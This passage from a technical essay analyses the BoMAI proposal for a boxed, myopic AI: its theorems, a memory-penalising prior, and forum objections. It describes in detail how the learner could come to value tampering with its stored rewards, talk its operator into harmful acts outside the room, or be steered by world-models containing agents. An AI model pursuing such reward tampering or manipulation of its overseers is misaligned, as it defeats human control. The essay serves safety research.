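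A finite sum of squares does make the exploration probability tend to zero, with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues add that it "essentially" means p(i) eventually falls faster than 1/√i, but strictly this does not follow. Suppose that p is 1/k in episode k⁴, for k = 1, 2, 3, …, and 0 in every other episode. The squares add up to about 1.64. In episode 10,000, where k is 10, the exploration probability is 0.1, which is ten times 1/√10,000, and that ratio grows at later peaks. The 2021 version applies the remark to the expected value of p(i), but the same example contradicts that too. Elsewhere, that version more accurately describes the decay as non-uniform.

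The theorem limits the average share of episodes that are exploratory. If B is the bound on the sum of squares, the expected number of exploratory episodes among the first n is at most √(nB), so their expected share is at most √(B/n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Their total number may still be infinite. If p(i) were 1/i, for example, the sum of squares would be finite, but the mentor would be needed again and again, with about 0.7 exploratory episodes expected between episodes one million and two million.

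Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that without this theorem, a general intelligence that depends on a human mentor would be less impressive. They suggest that many copies of BoMAI could eventually share a mentor. More realistically, people could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with BoMAI's performance, but they would then have no guarantee that it would keep improving.

### From accurate predictions to the mentor's reward

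The second theorem concerns BoMAI's predictions of what would happen if the mentor led the next episode. BoMAI's most probable world-model assigns a probability to every possible course of that episode. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the largest error in these probabilities shrinks to zero.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, infinitely often, the most probable world-model and the true one assign some course of events probabilities that differ by at least ε. At least one of them then gives those events a probability of ε or more. Let z be the lowest weight that BoMAI ever gives to the true world-model and the true mentor policy together. The most probable world-model always has at least as much weight as the true one, so BoMAI must give the events a probability of at least z · ε. If they happened, they would shift the relative weight of the two models by a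 definite amount. BoMAI therefore expects to learn at least a certain amount from the mentor, and its exploration probability cannot fall below a fixed positive level on those occasions. This contradicts the first theorem, which shows that the exploration probability goes to zero.

The argument needs z to be greater than zero, which requires a separate proof because misleading evidence can lower BoMAI's weight on the truth. Cohen and colleagues show that 1 divided by this weight never rises, on average, from one episode to the next. Such a quantity settles at a finite value with probability 1, so the weight cannot fall to zero. The 2020 paper treated the average as constant, and the 2021 version corrected this. BoMAI does not know z, so it cannot tell from a low exploration probability how accurate its predictions are.

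The third theorem gives the same result for episodes in which BoMAI acts for itself. It follows from a theorem of Hutter's. He proved in 2009 that an observer of a sequence of events who always predicts with the most probable hypothesis eventually makes nearly correct predictions about everything that will follow, provided the true hypothesis had some weight at the start. Cohen and colleagues imagine such an observer watching BoMAI. Once the exploration probability drops below one half, BoMAI acts for itself in most episodes, so large errors about its own policy would show up as errors in the observer's predictions.

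The fourth theorem, "Human-Level Intelligence", combines these results. Suppose BoMAI's estimates of expected reward are within 0.1 of the truth, both for its own plan and for the mentor's policy. If the mentor's true expected reward is 6, BoMAI predicts at least 5.9 for the mentor. BoMAI chose its own plan because no policy has a higher predicted reward, so it predicts at least 5.9 for that plan too. The plan's true expected reward is therefore at least 5.8. As the errors shrink, so does the largest possible shortfall. For any margin, BoMAI falls behind the mentor by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes.

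BoMAI's predictions may still be inaccurate for actions that neither it nor the mentor takes. If its world-model overrates such an action, BoMAI will eventually try it and learn from the result, but it may never find out that an action is underrated. The theorem therefore compares BoMAI with the mentor rather than with the best possible policy.

### What "human-level" means

BoMAI has to match only the particular person who serves as mentor. If the mentor is bad at chemistry, BoMAI has to do only as well as a bad chemist. It also has to match the mentor only in expected reward, which depends on what the operator chooses to reward.

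A less obvious limitation is that, before each episode, the theorem compares what BoMAI can expect to earn with what the mentor could expect to earn if she took over at that point, after everything BoMAI has already done. Suppose BoMAI offends the operators so badly in episode 50 that they never again give more than 2 out of 10. If the mentor took over in episode 51, she would get no more than 2 either. BoMAI therefore meets the theorem's standard by earning 2, even if the mentor would still be earning 8 had she been in charge from the beginning.

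Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, criticise guarantees of this kind. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. If it takes the second action, all its later actions are equally bad, so a comparison that starts from its own history counts it as successful. They include earlier work by Cohen and Hutter on learning from mentors in this criticism. BoMAI's guarantee has the same form.

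Their own algorithm meets a stricter standard. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, including the consequences of each one's mistakes. The average shortfall per timestep goes to zero, and so does the rate at which the agent asks for help. To prove this, they assume that the agent can measure how similar two situations are and that what it learns in one applies to others nearby. If describing a situation takes n numbers, their bound on the total shortfall over T timesteps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten numbers, reducing the bound on the average shortfall tenfold would take 10²² times as many timesteps.

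Some such assumption seems unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that in general an algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both only if the mentor's behaviour is, in a precise sense, simple enough to learn. BoMAI asks less and less in a very general class of environments, which is consistent with this result because BoMAI's reward guarantee permits catastrophes along the way. Many mistakes inside the room may be reversible, since a new operator can replace one who has lost patience. But if a text leads the operator to do lasting damage outside, the next episode does not undo it.

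Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do much better than its mentor, though they call this speculation. Their informal reason is that BoMAI draws every conclusion its observations support and plans perfectly from those conclusions, while probably no person comes close to learning everything they could from their observations. If the operator supplied enough data about cancer, BoMAI could learn a model that predicted the effects of treatments and then propose groundbreaking research, even if its mentor knew little about the subject.

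This is plausible, but BoMAI's world-model would have to predict the effects of a new treatment from data about other treatments, since by definition the mentor has not proposed the new one. The four theorems do not guarantee that these predictions will be accurate before BoMAI has proposed the treatment and seen the response. Even then, the operator in the sealed room can only judge the proposal, because he cannot test it on patients before the episode ends.

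### The truth must be among the hypotheses

All four theorems depend on Cohen and colleagues' Prior Support Assumption, which requires BoMAI's world-models to include the true world and its hypotheses about the mentor to include the mentor's true policy. If either had a prior weight of zero, its weight would stay at zero whatever the evidence, and the bound on exploration would involve dividing by zero.

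Suppose that the lever really gives a reward seven times in ten, which neither of BoMAI's two models allows for. As evidence accumulates, BoMAI will become almost certain of the model with a rate of five in ten, because it fits the evidence better than the model with a rate of nine in ten. The expected information gain then goes to zero, so BoMAI stops asking the mentor for help while its predictions are still wrong. The exploration probability measures only whether BoMAI expects to change its mind among the hypotheses it has, so it can't be used to detect that all of them are false.

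To avoid this, Cohen and colleagues make the set of hypotheses enormous. One way to satisfy the assumption is to include every computable world-model and every computable policy. The assumption then requires only that a computer with access to random numbers could simulate the world and the mentor's choices. This is a weak assumption, and few people who accept the rest of the approach would dispute it.

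The theorems also need the prior to have finite entropy, since otherwise BoMAI could keep learning from its mentor without limit. The 2020 paper requires this but leaves part of the prior unspecified. The 2021 version specifies how a world-model's weight depends on its program's size, as well as on the memory it uses during an episode, and proves that the entropy is finite.

This set of hypotheses is so large that no real machine could run the algorithm. To find the most probable world-model, BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives, and compare how well each fits the whole history. It would then have to consider every policy for the coming episode. Practical versions have to give up some of this generality. In the grid test, Mentee treated each square separately and estimated the value of its plans from 1,200 random samples, looking only six moves ahead.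 Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues note that an earlier mentor-guided method by Vanessa Kosoy, which also revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, assumes a finite number of hypotheses because the calculation is otherwise intractable.

A smaller set of world-models would make the calculation easier and could give the true one more weight, which would also tighten the bound on exploration. But the more models the designers remove, the more likely they are to remove the true one. If they instead keep every computable world-model, the set includes some that predict the rewards in the room correctly but attribute them to events outside it, and the four theorems do not rule out BoMAI selecting one of those.

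## How the learner is led to believe that outside events cannot pay

When the operator types a reward, the computer stores it in a memory cell. "The reward is what the operator entered" and "the reward is what the cell holds" then describe the same number, unless someone changes the cell.

### Two explanations of the same rewards

Cohen and colleagues use this example to show why the causal diagram is not enough for an agent that has to learn its world-model. They compare two world-models, called here the operator model and the storage model. The operator model simulates the world until the simulated operator enters a reward, then outputs that number. The storage model runs the simulation for another year and outputs whatever the cell holds at that point.

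As long as nobody has touched the cell, both models fit everything BoMAI has experienced, but they can lead it to choose different plans. In the earlier episode of ten timesteps, honest work earns 8. Suppose BoMAI could also word its answers so that the operator, once outside, would start a chain of events with a 90% chance of ending in someone changing all ten stored rewards to 1. This plan is worth 8 on the operator model, the same as honest work, but 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8 on the storage model. A BoMAI that used the storage model would therefore have a reason to seek power outside.

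Experience would not correct the mistake. BoMAI learns from the record on the same computer. After successful tampering, that record would show full reward, as the storage model had predicted, so the tampering would look like evidence for that model. Cohen and colleagues assume for their proofs that nobody has tampered with the computer.

Bayes' rule shows where the remedy has to come from. After a history h,

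w(storage | h) / w(operator | h) = [ w(storage) / w(operator) ] · [ P_storage(h) / P_operator(h) ].

While the two models make the same predictions, the last fraction is 1, so the ratio of their weights never changes and depends only on the prior.

AIXI's prior, which favours short programs, might already favour the operator model. In their 2019 draft, Cohen and colleagues outlined the operator model in nine lines and the storage model in 24. The storage model is longer because the contents of the cell a year later may depend on what BoMAI does in the meantime, so the program has to predict BoMAI's later actions and rewind its simulation whenever a prediction is wrong. But Cohen and colleagues considered this only weak evidence about which program would be simpler. They were not willing to rely on it, so they designed a prior that penalises a resource other than program length.

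### A prior that charges for memory

In the published design, each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite number of internal states that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It has five tapes:

- an action tape, from which it reads BoMAI's actions;
- a noise tape of random bits, which it uses to simulate chance events;
- an output tape, on which it writes the predicted observations and rewards;
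- a work tape of ℓ cells;
- a work tape of unlimited length.

The machine alternates between two phases. During an episode, it reads actions and writes predictions, but it cannot move along the unlimited tape, so it must compute in the ℓ cells. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape freely but cannot write predictions. It returns to the restricted phase as soon as it moves to the next action.

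The operator model suits this arrangement. Between episodes, it can simulate the whole world on the unlimited tape until the operator locks the door, then copy the state of the room to the short tape. During the episode, it needs to simulate only the room, since BoMAI cannot yet affect anything outside it. After the episode, it can return to the unlimited tape and compute what happened outside in the meantime. In effect, it models the outside world as frozen during the episode. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent has no incentive to intervene in a world it believes is frozen.

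The storage model cannot put off this work. It has to output the reward for the third timestep before it reads the fourth action, and that reward depends on what the operator and everyone he meets will do over the following year. It has to simulate all of this in its ℓ cells. It could do some of the calculation beforehand on the unlimited tape, but during the episode it could use only the results that fit on the short tape.

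The prior penalises each of those cells. In the 2020 version, a world-model's prior weight is proportional to

w · β^ℓ,

where w is a weight that depends only on the program, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Each extra cell multiplies the weight by β. The unlimited tape costs nothing.

Suppose the operator model needs 1,000 cells and the storage model needs 1,050. If β is ½, the extra 50 cells divide the storage model's weight by 2⁵⁰. Making the storage model's program 20 bits shorter would multiply its weight by about a million, but the operator model would still start with about a billion times more weight. If the storage model needed only five extra cells, the same 20 bits would give it 2¹⁵ times the operator model's weight, and β would have to be below 1/16 for the operator model to start with more. The smaller β is, the less a shorter program can make up for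 using more memory.

A Turing machine can also store information in its internal state. A machine with 2¹⁰⁰ states could store 100 bits without using any tape, and under the 2020 prior a harmful world-model might avoid the penalty this way. The 2021 version therefore defines the space used by a world-model with S states as ℓ + log₂ S, because doubling the number of states adds as much memory as one more cell. The prior weight is proportional to β^(ℓ + log₂ S) / (S² · N_S), where N_S is the number of Turing machines with S states.

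This prior replaced a more awkward arrangement in the 2019 draft, which penalised computing time instead of memory and put an antechamber outside the door. After each episode, a random draw decided whether the operator had to take a drug there that would make him forget it. The storage model would have to guess the result of the draw to simulate what followed, and Cohen and colleagues assumed that every wrong guess would waste some computation, making this model slower than the true one. A probability of one half would separate the models best, but the operator would then forget half of what BoMAI told him. In a February 2020 note in the forum thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen called this assumption obsolete and the new prior "much better".

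### What makes a world-model benign

To prove that the prior works, Cohen and colleagues had to define a benign world-model, which they did by comparing a world-model's predictions with things in the real world. They could not inspect the program for a representation of the outside world, because it may not contain anything that a person would recognise as one. Nor could they require that outside events not cause its rewards, because a program's output is only a number in a calculation, and nothing outside the room causes it.

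A real-world feature F is a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to some or all possible states of the world. One example is the last reward the operator entered. The feature must be "properly timed", meaning that it has a value at some moment between any two consecutive actions, whatever the actions are. F(i, j) is its first value after BoMAI's action at timestep j of episode i.

A world-model ν models F if, for every infinite sequence of actions α, every timestep (i, j) and every number x,

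P_ν( r(i, j) = x | α ) = P_real( F(i, j) = x | α ).

Here only the actions in α up to timestep (i, j) matter. The left side is the probability the world-model assigns to a reward of x after those actions. The right side is the probability that the feature would have the value x if BoMAI really took them.

A world-model is benign if it models some feature F such that F(i, j) does not causally depend on any outside event that itself causally depends on the actions of episode i.

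The operator model is benign because it models the reward that the operator enters. That number may depend on the outside world as it was before the episode, but not on anything outside the box that BoMAI has affected since the episode began. The storage model is not benign. Its predictions match the operator's entries for most sequences of actions, but not for a sequence that would lead someone to change the cell. The cell's contents a year later are not a properly timed feature, because they do not exist yet when BoMAI takes its next action, and a world-model that matches no suitable feature is not benign either.

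If BoMAI plans with a benign world-model, getting more reward in the model is the same as getting a higher value of F in the real world. Nothing BoMAI causes outside the box during an episode can change F in that episode, so according to its own beliefs, it has no control incentive on the outside world. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent unambitious.

The theorem also needs a measure of accuracy. Given BoMAI's history up to episode i, a world-model is ε-accurate on-policy if the probability it assigns to any future event differs from the true probability by at most ε. If ε is 0.01, an event with a true probability of 30% must have a predicted probability between 29% and 31%, however distant or complicated the event is. "On-policy" means that both probabilities assume BoMAI will act as it actually does, so the measure doesn't cover predictions about texts that BoMAI never displays.

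Under the Space Requirements Assumption, if ε is small enough, then with probability 1, in every episode, every world-model that is ε-accurate on-policy but not benign uses more space than the true world-model, μ. The idea is that an accurate model must already simulate the room, so simulating the outside world too takes extra memory. The theorem could follow from this assumption even if the assumption is false.

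The assumption also requires the room to be sealed. If BoMAI's actions could affect the outside world during an episode, and the outside world could then affect that episode's rewards, the true world-model would not be benign. The assumption would then be false, because the true world-model cannot use more space than itself.

### Ruling out the larger world-models

Cohen and colleagues first prove a lemma about memory alone, which is Lemma 1 in the 2020 paper and Lemma 4 in the 2021 version. Let ν̂(i) be BoMAI's most probable world-model at the start of episode i. The lemma states that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, ν̂(i) never uses more space than μ. In symbols,

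lim_{β→0} inf_π P[ there is an i₀ such that Space(ν̂(i)) ≤ Space(μ) for all i > i₀ ] = 1.

The term inf_π means the result holds even for the policy that makes this probability lowest. This is necessary because changing β changes BoMAI's beliefs and therefore its behaviour.

The proof treats all the world-models that use more space than μ as a single model. Let W be the sum of their prior weights, and let ρ be their average, weighted by those priors. After a history h, the combined model scores W · P_ρ(h), which is the sum of the scores w(ν) · P_ν(h) of all its members. If one of the larger models is BoMAI's most probable world-model, its score is at least as high as that of μ. The combined score must then be at least as high too:

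W · P_ρ(h) ≥ w(μ) · P_μ(h).

This can be rearranged as

P_ρ(h) / P_μ(h) ≥ w(μ) / W.

If β is small enough, the larger models start with less total weight than μ. To overtake μ, they would have to predict events better than the truth by a factor of at least c = w(μ) / W.

A larger world-model is unlikely ever to become the most probable one, because a false model rarely predicts events much better than the true one. The ratio P_ρ(h) / P_μ(h) behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a game that is at best fair. His chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 in 100. If it were higher, he could stop whenever he reached $100 and have more than $1 on average, which is impossible in such a game. In the same way, the ratio reaches c with probability at most 1/c. The probability that a larger world-model ever becomes the most probable one is therefore at most W / w(μ).

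The weight of every larger model contains a higher power of β than the weight of μ does. As β approaches 0, W / w(μ) does too, which proves the lemma. The argument proves slightly more than the lemma states, since it limits the chance that a larger model leads in any episode, including the early ones.

Cohen and colleagues also claim a converse, that if the most probable model is no larger than μ, it remains the most probable after the larger models are combined. This is not always true, because a model with 30% of the weight might be more probable than any of a thousand larger models with less than 1% each, but less probable than all of them combined, at 60%. The error doesn't affect the proof, which uses only the direction given above.

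### How small β must be

Cohen and colleagues require only a "sufficiently extreme" penalty. The following calculation, which is not theirs, uses their 2020 prior and assumes that the program weights w sum to at most 1.

Suppose that the true world-model has program weight w and needs L cells. Its prior weight is then proportional to w · β^L. Every larger model has at least L + 1 cells, so their total weight is at most proportional to

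β^(L+1) + β^(L+2) + β^(L+3) + … = β^(L+1) / (1 − β).

The true model therefore outweighs all the larger ones together by a factor of at least

w · (1 − β) / β.

For this factor to exceed c, the designers need

β / (1 − β) < w / c.

L cancels out of the condition because every weight contains the factor β^L. Only the weight of the true world-model's program matters, not the number of cells the model needs.

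Suppose that this program is 1,000 bits long, about as much information as 125 typed characters, and that its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If the designers want less than a 1% chance that a larger model ever leads, they need c = 100, so β must be below about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ / 100, or roughly 10⁻³⁰³. A program that could simulate the room, the operator and the rest of the world might well be much longer. If it were a million bits long, β would have to be below about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³².

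The designers would have to choose β without knowing what this program is, so they would need an upper limit on its length. Many programs simulate the true world perfectly, and the limit would have to apply to the one that uses the least memory, because the Space Requirements Assumption is most plausible if μ is that program. It might be longer than the others, since programmers often have to add instructions to save memory.

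The requirement is so severe because harmful world-models are assumed only to need more memory, which might mean a single extra cell. If every accurate model that was not benign needed at least k extra cells, BoMAI would be safe from all of them as long as β^k / (1 − β) was below w / c. For the 1,000-bit program and k = 1,000, a β just under ½ would be enough. It would therefore help the designers a great deal to know how much more memory the harmful models need.

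The 2021 prior requires a far smaller β than the 2020 one because it counts internal states as memory, so the space used by two models can differ by much less than one cell. If the true machine has 100 states, a machine with 101 states and the same tape uses only 0.014 of a cell more. To reduce that machine's relative weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁷, about what the 1,000-bit example requires, β would have to be about 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰. Some machines with more states and shorter tapes come even closer to the true machine's total space. The lemma still holds in the limit, but the condition on β is no longer as simple.

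A very small β also reduces the prior weight of the true world-model, so BoMAI needs more evidence before it can recognise that model as true.

### Why the most probable world-model becomes benign

The main safety result, Theorem 5, is called "Eventual Benignity". It states that

lim_{β→0} P[ there is an i₀ such that ν̂(i) is benign for all i > i₀ ] = 1.

The probability here is for BoMAI's own policy in the true world. The proof combines three facts.

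1. BoMAI's most probable world-model is eventually ε-accurate on-policy, with probability 1. This follows from the same theorem as BoMAI's accuracy in episodes where it acts for itself. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, proved it without assuming that events are independent of one another or follow a pattern that stays the same over time.
2. In every episode, any world-model that is ε-accurate on-policy but not benign uses more space than μ, with probability 1. This is the Space Requirements Assumption.
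3. BoMAI's most probable world-model eventually uses no more space than μ. This is the lemma, and its probability approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

Suppose that all three hold, and take an episode late enough for the accuracy and memory results to apply. If the most probable world-model were not benign in that episode, its accuracy would imply that it used more space than μ. This would contradict the lemma, so the model must be benign. The first two facts have probability 1, so the theorem's conclusion is at least as probable as the lemma's.

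For any particular β, the result is therefore not certain. With c = 100, BoMAI's most probable world-model eventually becomes and stays benign with a probability of at least 99%. The remaining 1% allows for histories in which a harmful model gains an advantage by luck. Suppose that the operator's first ten replies depend on coin tosses. The true model gives each sequence a probability of 1/1,024. A larger model might have one sequence built in and predict the same rewards as the true model in every later episode, but represent them as the contents of the memory cell. If that sequence occurs, the larger model's weight rises 1,024-fold relative to the true model's, which puts it ahead if it started with 1/500 of the true model's weight. From then on both models make the same predictions, so further experience does not remove the advantage.

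The luck has to come while the models still disagree, and designers can make it as unlikely as they want by reducing β, but they cannot rule it out. The 2019 draft had a stronger theorem, in which the most probable world-model would become benign with probability 1 once β was below some threshold. The published theorem is weaker but no longer needs the drug or the assumption about wasted computation.

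The theorem does not specify when i₀ occurs. Before then, a small world-model may rank highest even though it is inaccurate and not benign, because the lemma excludes only models that use more space than the true one.

### How much the definition demands

The definition of a benign world-model, read literally, is too easy to satisfy, because Cohen and colleagues allow a feature to be any function of the state of the world. Suppose for simplicity that the storage model makes its predictions without using random bits. Its output then depends only on BoMAI's actions so far, which the computer in the room logs. One function of the state of the world is therefore "the number that the storage model's program would output, given the actions in this log". The storage model matches that feature perfectly, and the feature depends on nothing outside the room, so the model would count as benign even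 though BoMAI would use it to plan a takeover.

The same trick would make every world-model without random bits benign, so the theorem would establish almost nothing about BoMAI's goals. The definition needs to exclude artificial features like this one and keep ordinary ones, such as what the operator typed. Cohen and colleagues do not say how to do this. They leave the question of what a state of the world is to metaphysics, and they acknowledge that making their definition of proper timing mathematically precise would be an enormous project, though they think it is possible in principle.

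Excluding artificial features makes the definition very strict, because a benign world-model must then match one of the remaining features exactly after every possible sequence of actions. BoMAI will try almost none of these sequences. If the screen shows 100 characters and each can be one of 30 symbols, there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ possible texts for a single timestep. Experience can show that a world-model is accurate about the texts that BoMAI and its mentor choose, but the definition also covers all the others.

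Suppose that a world-model agrees with the true one about everything except one text, the letter q repeated 100 times. The operator would give this text a reward of 0, but the world-model predicts 0.5. BoMAI can always expect more from some other text, so it never displays this one and never discovers the mistake. No ordinary feature of the world matches the model's predictions, so the model is not benign, but it gives BoMAI no reason to pursue anything outside the room.

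The Space Requirements Assumption must also hold for this model, which means that a program with one harmless mistake, about a text that nobody will ever display, must use more memory than the true world-model. The argument that simulating the outside world takes extra memory does not support this, because the mistaken program simulates no more of the outside world than the true one does.

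## Whether harmful world-models really need more memory

The harmless mistake about a row of q's suggests that the Space Requirements Assumption is too broad as written. A narrower assumption would work nearly as well. It would cover only world-models that, like the storage model, give BoMAI a reason to cause events outside the room.

For harmful world-models, Cohen and colleagues rely on the intuition that simulating the outside world along with the room takes extra memory. They add that finite memory is enough to simulate the room itself, because it has a finite number of possible configurations.

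The intuition is reasonable for typical programs, but the assumption covers every program. It would be false if even one harmful world-model were accurate and needed no more memory than the true one.

### The evidence from OpenAI Gym

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks on which programmers compare reinforcement learners. They tested a much simpler claim, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. For each task, they chose the agent with the smallest network among those that used a neural network and scored above the median. They used the number of units in the network's widest hidden layer as a proxy for memory. Their proxy for the size of the environment was its state dimension, which is how many numbers describe the situation at any moment. Ten tasks remained after they left out those in which the agent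 sees raw pixels, where state dimension is a poor measure of size, and several others that had no eligible agent.

| Task | State dimension | Widest layer |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
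| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

The tasks rank in nearly the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, or about 0.8 without the two BipedalWalker tasks. The trend is real, but it provides little evidence about world-models.

One problem is that several of these agents use methods such as deep Q-learning, which learn what to do without learning to predict the next state. Acting well can be much easier than predicting. For example, an agent can do well at balancing a pole on a cart by pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole is falling, without a detailed model of the pole. The size of an agent's network may therefore reflect how hard the task is to control rather than how much there is to simulate.

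Another problem is that the assumption is about the least memory a program needs, and the smallest network on the leaderboard may be far larger than the smallest one that would work. Programmers chose these widths without competing to use the fewest units. The value 64 appears three times, which looks more like habit than necessity.

Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they included it mostly to show that people can test the assumption. They say the next test should compare an environment with a strict superset of it, which contains everything in the first environment and more. For example, it could compare a room with the same room plus the world around it. A pendulum and a walking robot don't qualify, because the pendulum is not part of the robot. They found no existing data for such a test. The closest case in their table is BipedalWalker. Its "hardcore" version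 adds obstacles for the same robot, and the agent for that version has a wider network. But different programmers built the two agents with different methods, and both tasks have a state dimension of 24, so they are equally large by the chosen measure.

Even the superset test would be incomplete, because the assumption compares programs that meet different standards. The true world-model has to be right about every text BoMAI could display, while a harmful model has to be right only about what actually happens. The harmful model cannot be slightly wrong in every episode, because the measure of accuracy covers the whole future and such errors would add up. But it can be completely wrong about texts that BoMAI never displays, which may save memory. A fair test would let the model of the larger environment be wrong about situations that never arise.

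### Borrowing the operator's forecast

In the forum thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a commenter pointed out that a harmless world-model may also need to simulate the future outside the room. The operator thinks about what will happen after he leaves, and this affects what he types, so a model might simulate those later events to predict his replies. If harmless models already do this, a harmful one need not be slower.

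David Krueger, who won $20 for his version of the objection, considered the obvious answer that the model could simulate the operator's brain in detail and find the operator's forecast there. The forecast would then be an event inside the room. But Krueger expected people to use good but imperfect models, for which simulating the outside world might be easier than simulating the operator's beliefs about it.

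Cohen conceded that if the operator's forecast is about as accurate as the world-model itself, a clever harmful model could reuse the work that went into the forecast when it calculates what really happens. But to predict later episodes, a model has to simulate every outside event that affects them, and the operator never thinks of most of these. Cohen said his argument needed only that the work not be perfectly reusable. He wanted to prove this from the general principle that the quickest way to simulate one course of events never includes simulating another that is incompatible with it, but he could not find a way to formalise the principle. The first commenter doubted that it was true in general. In a fractal world, for example, every detail of one course of events might reappear later in the other. The commenter thought a proof would need specific assumptions, perhaps about physics.

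This exchange was about the 2019 version, which penalised time, but the objection also applies to memory. The simulated operator's forecast already occupies some cells, and the storage model could read it there. Suppose keeping track of the outside world would take 50 extra cells and the forecast saves 45. The assumption still holds, because five extra cells remain, but the penalty has to be much harsher. In the earlier example, with a 1,000-bit program and a 1% risk, β would have to be below about one in a million with 50 extra cells, and below about 10⁻⁶¹ with five.

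A variant of the storage model needs hardly any extra memory. It outputs a reward of 1 if the operator has firmly decided to change the stored rewards after he leaves, and otherwise outputs the reward he entered. If he usually does what he decides to do, this is close to predicting the contents of the cell, but it depends only on his brain, which every accurate model already simulates. The variant even counts as benign, because the decision happens inside the room and does not depend on anything BoMAI has caused outside. But a BoMAI that planned with it would try to talk the operator into tampering. If he agreed but then changed his mind, the record would contain the rewards he had typed, which would be evidence against the model. If he went through with it, the record would appear to confirm the model.

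### Low predictions that BoMAI never tests

Another commenter in the thread described a world-model that could steer BoMAI with false predictions. The model correctly predicts the outcome of anything the mentor might do. It also singles out one other text that would earn at least as much as the mentor's best and predicts that text's reward correctly. It predicts low rewards for all remaining texts.

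Suppose the mentor's best text earns 0.7. Text A would earn 0.9 and do no harm. Text B would earn 0.8 and lead the operator to do something disastrous after he leaves. The model predicts 0.7 for the mentor's text, 0 for A and 0.8 for B. BoMAI displays B and receives 0.8, as predicted. It never displays A, so it never discovers that its prediction for A is wrong. Since it also earns more than its mentor, its behaviour is consistent with all four intelligence theorems.

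The commenter added that this model could save computation, because it can return 0 for an unwanted text without simulating anything, while the true world-model has to compute the operator's response to every text.

Cohen replied that the answer depends on how the model selects the text. If the model selects text for its effects outside the room, the predicted rewards depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions cause, so the model is not benign and his assumption about wasted computation rules it out. If the model selects the text in some other way, it is benign. He also said that the prior counted only the computation for actions BoMAI actually takes, so shortcuts for other actions would not help. The commenter accepted this, but the published version of BoMAI changed what the prior counts.

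### Agents inside a world-model

BoMAI's world-models are all the programs of a certain kind. Wei Dai and Paul Christiano argued in the thread that the highest-scoring one might well select texts for their effects on the world, even though nobody wrote it by hand, because it might contain reasoning agents with aims of their own.

Cohen imagines this happening through a program that simulates a very simple universe. The universe might resemble Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, with some randomness added. Given enough time, intelligent life might evolve there. The program takes its predictions from some part of that universe, so inhabitants who discovered this could control what it predicts. If they wanted influence outside their universe, they would first predict BoMAI's observations accurately, so that BoMAI gave their program more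 weight. They would make a false prediction only when it could make BoMAI display a text that served their aims. The program could be short, because it would contain only the rules of the universe and a way of reading the output.

Dai cited sources saying that an ordinary computer needs exponential time to simulate a quantum system. If so, a prior that penalises time would give the true physics a tiny initial weight. BoMAI would then use faster approximations for a very long time, and Dai suspected that the best of these would come from an intelligent agent. He compared the problem to finding the shortest program that gets a robot from a planet with no technology to another star. A program that listed every invention the robot needs would be enormous, so a general intelligence that could invent things along the way would probably be shorter. It would not need to value space travel for its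 own sake, since many other goals would also give it a reason to leave.

Christiano put the argument in terms of program length. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to specify and a good, fast approximation takes N bits, where N is much larger than n. The approximation is long because it includes all the shortcuts that scientists would discover by studying the laws. A program that states the approximation directly needs all N bits, while a program containing agents who do science needs only n bits plus the bits that specify the agents, who then work out the shortcuts themselves. As an invented example, if the approximation takes 100,000 bits, the laws 1,000 and the agents 5,000, the program with the agents starts with 2⁹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as much weight.

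The simplest of Cohen's three main replies was that "predict well, then deviate" takes more to specify than "predict well". If agents can find a good method of prediction, some other program can use the same method without the plan to deviate, and that program should be shorter and faster. This is convincing when prediction and deviation are separate parts of a program, but less so for Dai's agents, which predict well because this serves some further goal. Their programs contain no separate instruction to predict, so removing the goal would also remove the reason for predicting.

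He next replied that agents in a simulated universe have to run their calculations inside it, which is slower than running them directly. He was 75% confident that the slowdown would be enormous for evolved life and 97% confident that it would be at least twofold. A commenter answered that a small flaw in the simulated physics might let the inhabitants run code directly on the underlying machine. Dai doubted that every kind of machine would allow this, and Cohen pointed out that each of BoMAI's world-models is a separate Turing machine, so there is no general-purpose machine underneath to take over. Another answer was that building the most heavily used part of the prediction method into the program would recover most of the lost time. Cohen replied that building in more parts would make the program longer, until it lost its advantage.

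Cohen's last reply was that BoMAI plans with only the most probable world-model. Suppose that 50 programs containing agents have 1% of the weight each, and an honest predictor has 2%. In an average over all models, the agents would have 50% of the weight, and Cohen thought that even a fiftieth of the weight might be enough for them to take over. BoMAI would instead plan with the honest predictor alone. This reply works only if no single program containing agents has more weight than the honest predictor. A commenter argued that selecting the most probable model is much like drawing one at random from the prior, so if most of the weight belongs to programs with agents, the selected model probably contains agents too.

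At one point, Cohen estimated about a one in five chance that such agents would dominate the prior he had first posted. He conceded that this chance was very high, and did not claim to have settled the matter.

### The debate about the universal prior

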